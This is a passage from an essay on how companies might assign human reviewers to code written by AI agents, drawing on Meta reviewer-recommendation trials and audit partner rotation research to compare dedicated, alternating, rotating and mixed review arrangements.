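Simulations also can't show whether people will accept the reviewer a program suggests. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports live randomized trials of this at Meta. In one, covering 28,000 authors, the program favoured reviewers with a lighter workload. Authors chose these reviewers if they had reasonable expertise, and otherwise looked further down the list for someone more experienced. Review time didn't change. Programmers evidently value familiarity enough to pass over a suggested reviewer who lacks it.

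An earlier Meta system recommended whoever had last edited the lines being changed, and engineers complained that it picked people who had since moved to other projects. In its replacement, the best predictor of who would do a review was how long a candidate had recently spent looking at the same author's changes. This accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power, while having edited the files before accounted for 5%. Time spent on an author's changes could be a misleading signal when the author is an agent. If one agent submits changes to the shop's refunds, stock system and website, a reviewer who has read hundreds of its pull requests may still know nothing about refunds.

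### Mixed arrangements

A company can also choose something between keeping one permanent reviewer and using a new one every time. The table compares several arrangements over ten reviews, using the first example, in which a new reviewer needs six hours to acquire context.

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| One dedicated reviewer | 30.5 |
| A handover after five reviews | 36 |
| The same handover, with both people reviewing the fifth change | 38.5 |
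| One dedicated reviewer, with an outsider also reviewing one change | 38.5 |
| Two alternating reviewers | 40 |
| A new reviewer each time | 80 |

All the mixed arrangements cost far less than constant rotation, and the differences between them are small enough that accuracy should decide.

Auditing offers some support for overlapping terms. Incoming partners at large clients reportedly "shadow" the outgoing partner for up to two years, and Gipper, Hail and Leuz found signs of this in partners' hours. At large clients, partners' combined hours rose about 4% in the last year of a term, although the lead partner's fell about 16%. The next lead partner's hours then showed no clear increase in the first year, compared with a rise of almost 6% at small clients, where the researchers found no sign of shadowing. This evidence is indirect because the two sets of hours come from different years.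 In the published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, they still treat shadowing as one of the costly ways in which audit firms limit disruption.

Similar evidence supports staggering terms so that only one experienced person leaves at a time. Faulty accounts became more common after several senior people changed together, which is a reason not to replace the shop's maintainer and its technical lead in the same month. Nobody has tested this with code reviewers, but it is one of the easiest precautions to take, since it changes only the dates of the handovers.

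The evidence is better for adding a second reviewer to selected changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomized trial at Meta in which a model picked out the 5% of changes most likely to cause a fault. Of 15,794 such changes, about half went through the usual process. For the others, the software assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another leading candidate. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

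With the extra reviewer and the warning, 9.6% more changes ended up below the risk threshold, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The time from publication to completion rose by less than half a percent. The trial can't separate the reviewer's effect from the warning's, and the risk score is a model's prediction, not a count of faults. Even so, this is the only one of these arrangements that researchers have tested on real reviews in a randomized trial.

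Engineers in that trial complained that the extra reviewers often weren't the best people for the change. Paraspatki and colleagues therefore built a second recommender that gave more weight to candidates' recent work on the relevant files and with the author, and compared it with the old one on 5,372 risky changes. With the new one, the recommended reviewers commented about 10% more, and reviewers spent about 11% longer looking at the changes. The increase in time was only just statistically significant, and the final risk scores didn't clearly improve. Still, E may depend on who does the review. A reviewer who knows the refund code may take longer than an outsider because she knows more things to check.

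The case for bringing in an outsider periodically rests mostly on reasoning. The rise in announced corrections after a change of audit team suggests that newcomers find old errors, but those newcomers took over the whole audit and worked on it for months. An outsider reviewing one pull request at the shop would have to spend the six hours on context to have a similar chance. It would make sense to ask that person to question the dedicated reviewer's assumptions, such as whether the nightly program still runs, instead of checking the same lines again. Choosing the change at random may also help, because the dedicated reviewer has a reason to stay careful with all her approvals if she doesn't know which ones a colleague will check.

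Only the simulations and the formula support alternating between two reviewers. Alternating would keep both familiar with the refund code and let each see the other's decisions, but each might leave the difficult questions to the other. Another of Meta's trials shows how easily this happens. When authors assigned a change only to a team, Rigby and colleagues had the software randomly name one of its top three candidates as the reviewer. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review, with no sign that reviewers were rushing. Two people who share a project should therefore know whose turn it is.

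How long a dedicated reviewer should stay is an open question in software. Audit partners are limited to five years and nuclear inspectors to seven, but the things they inspect change slowly. When agents rewrite code every few months, a reviewer's mistaken beliefs about particular files may go out of date before they do much harm. Her habit of trusting the agent could last much longer, so a company might do better to hand the project to a new reviewer when she starts reading less closely, rather than after a fixed number of years.
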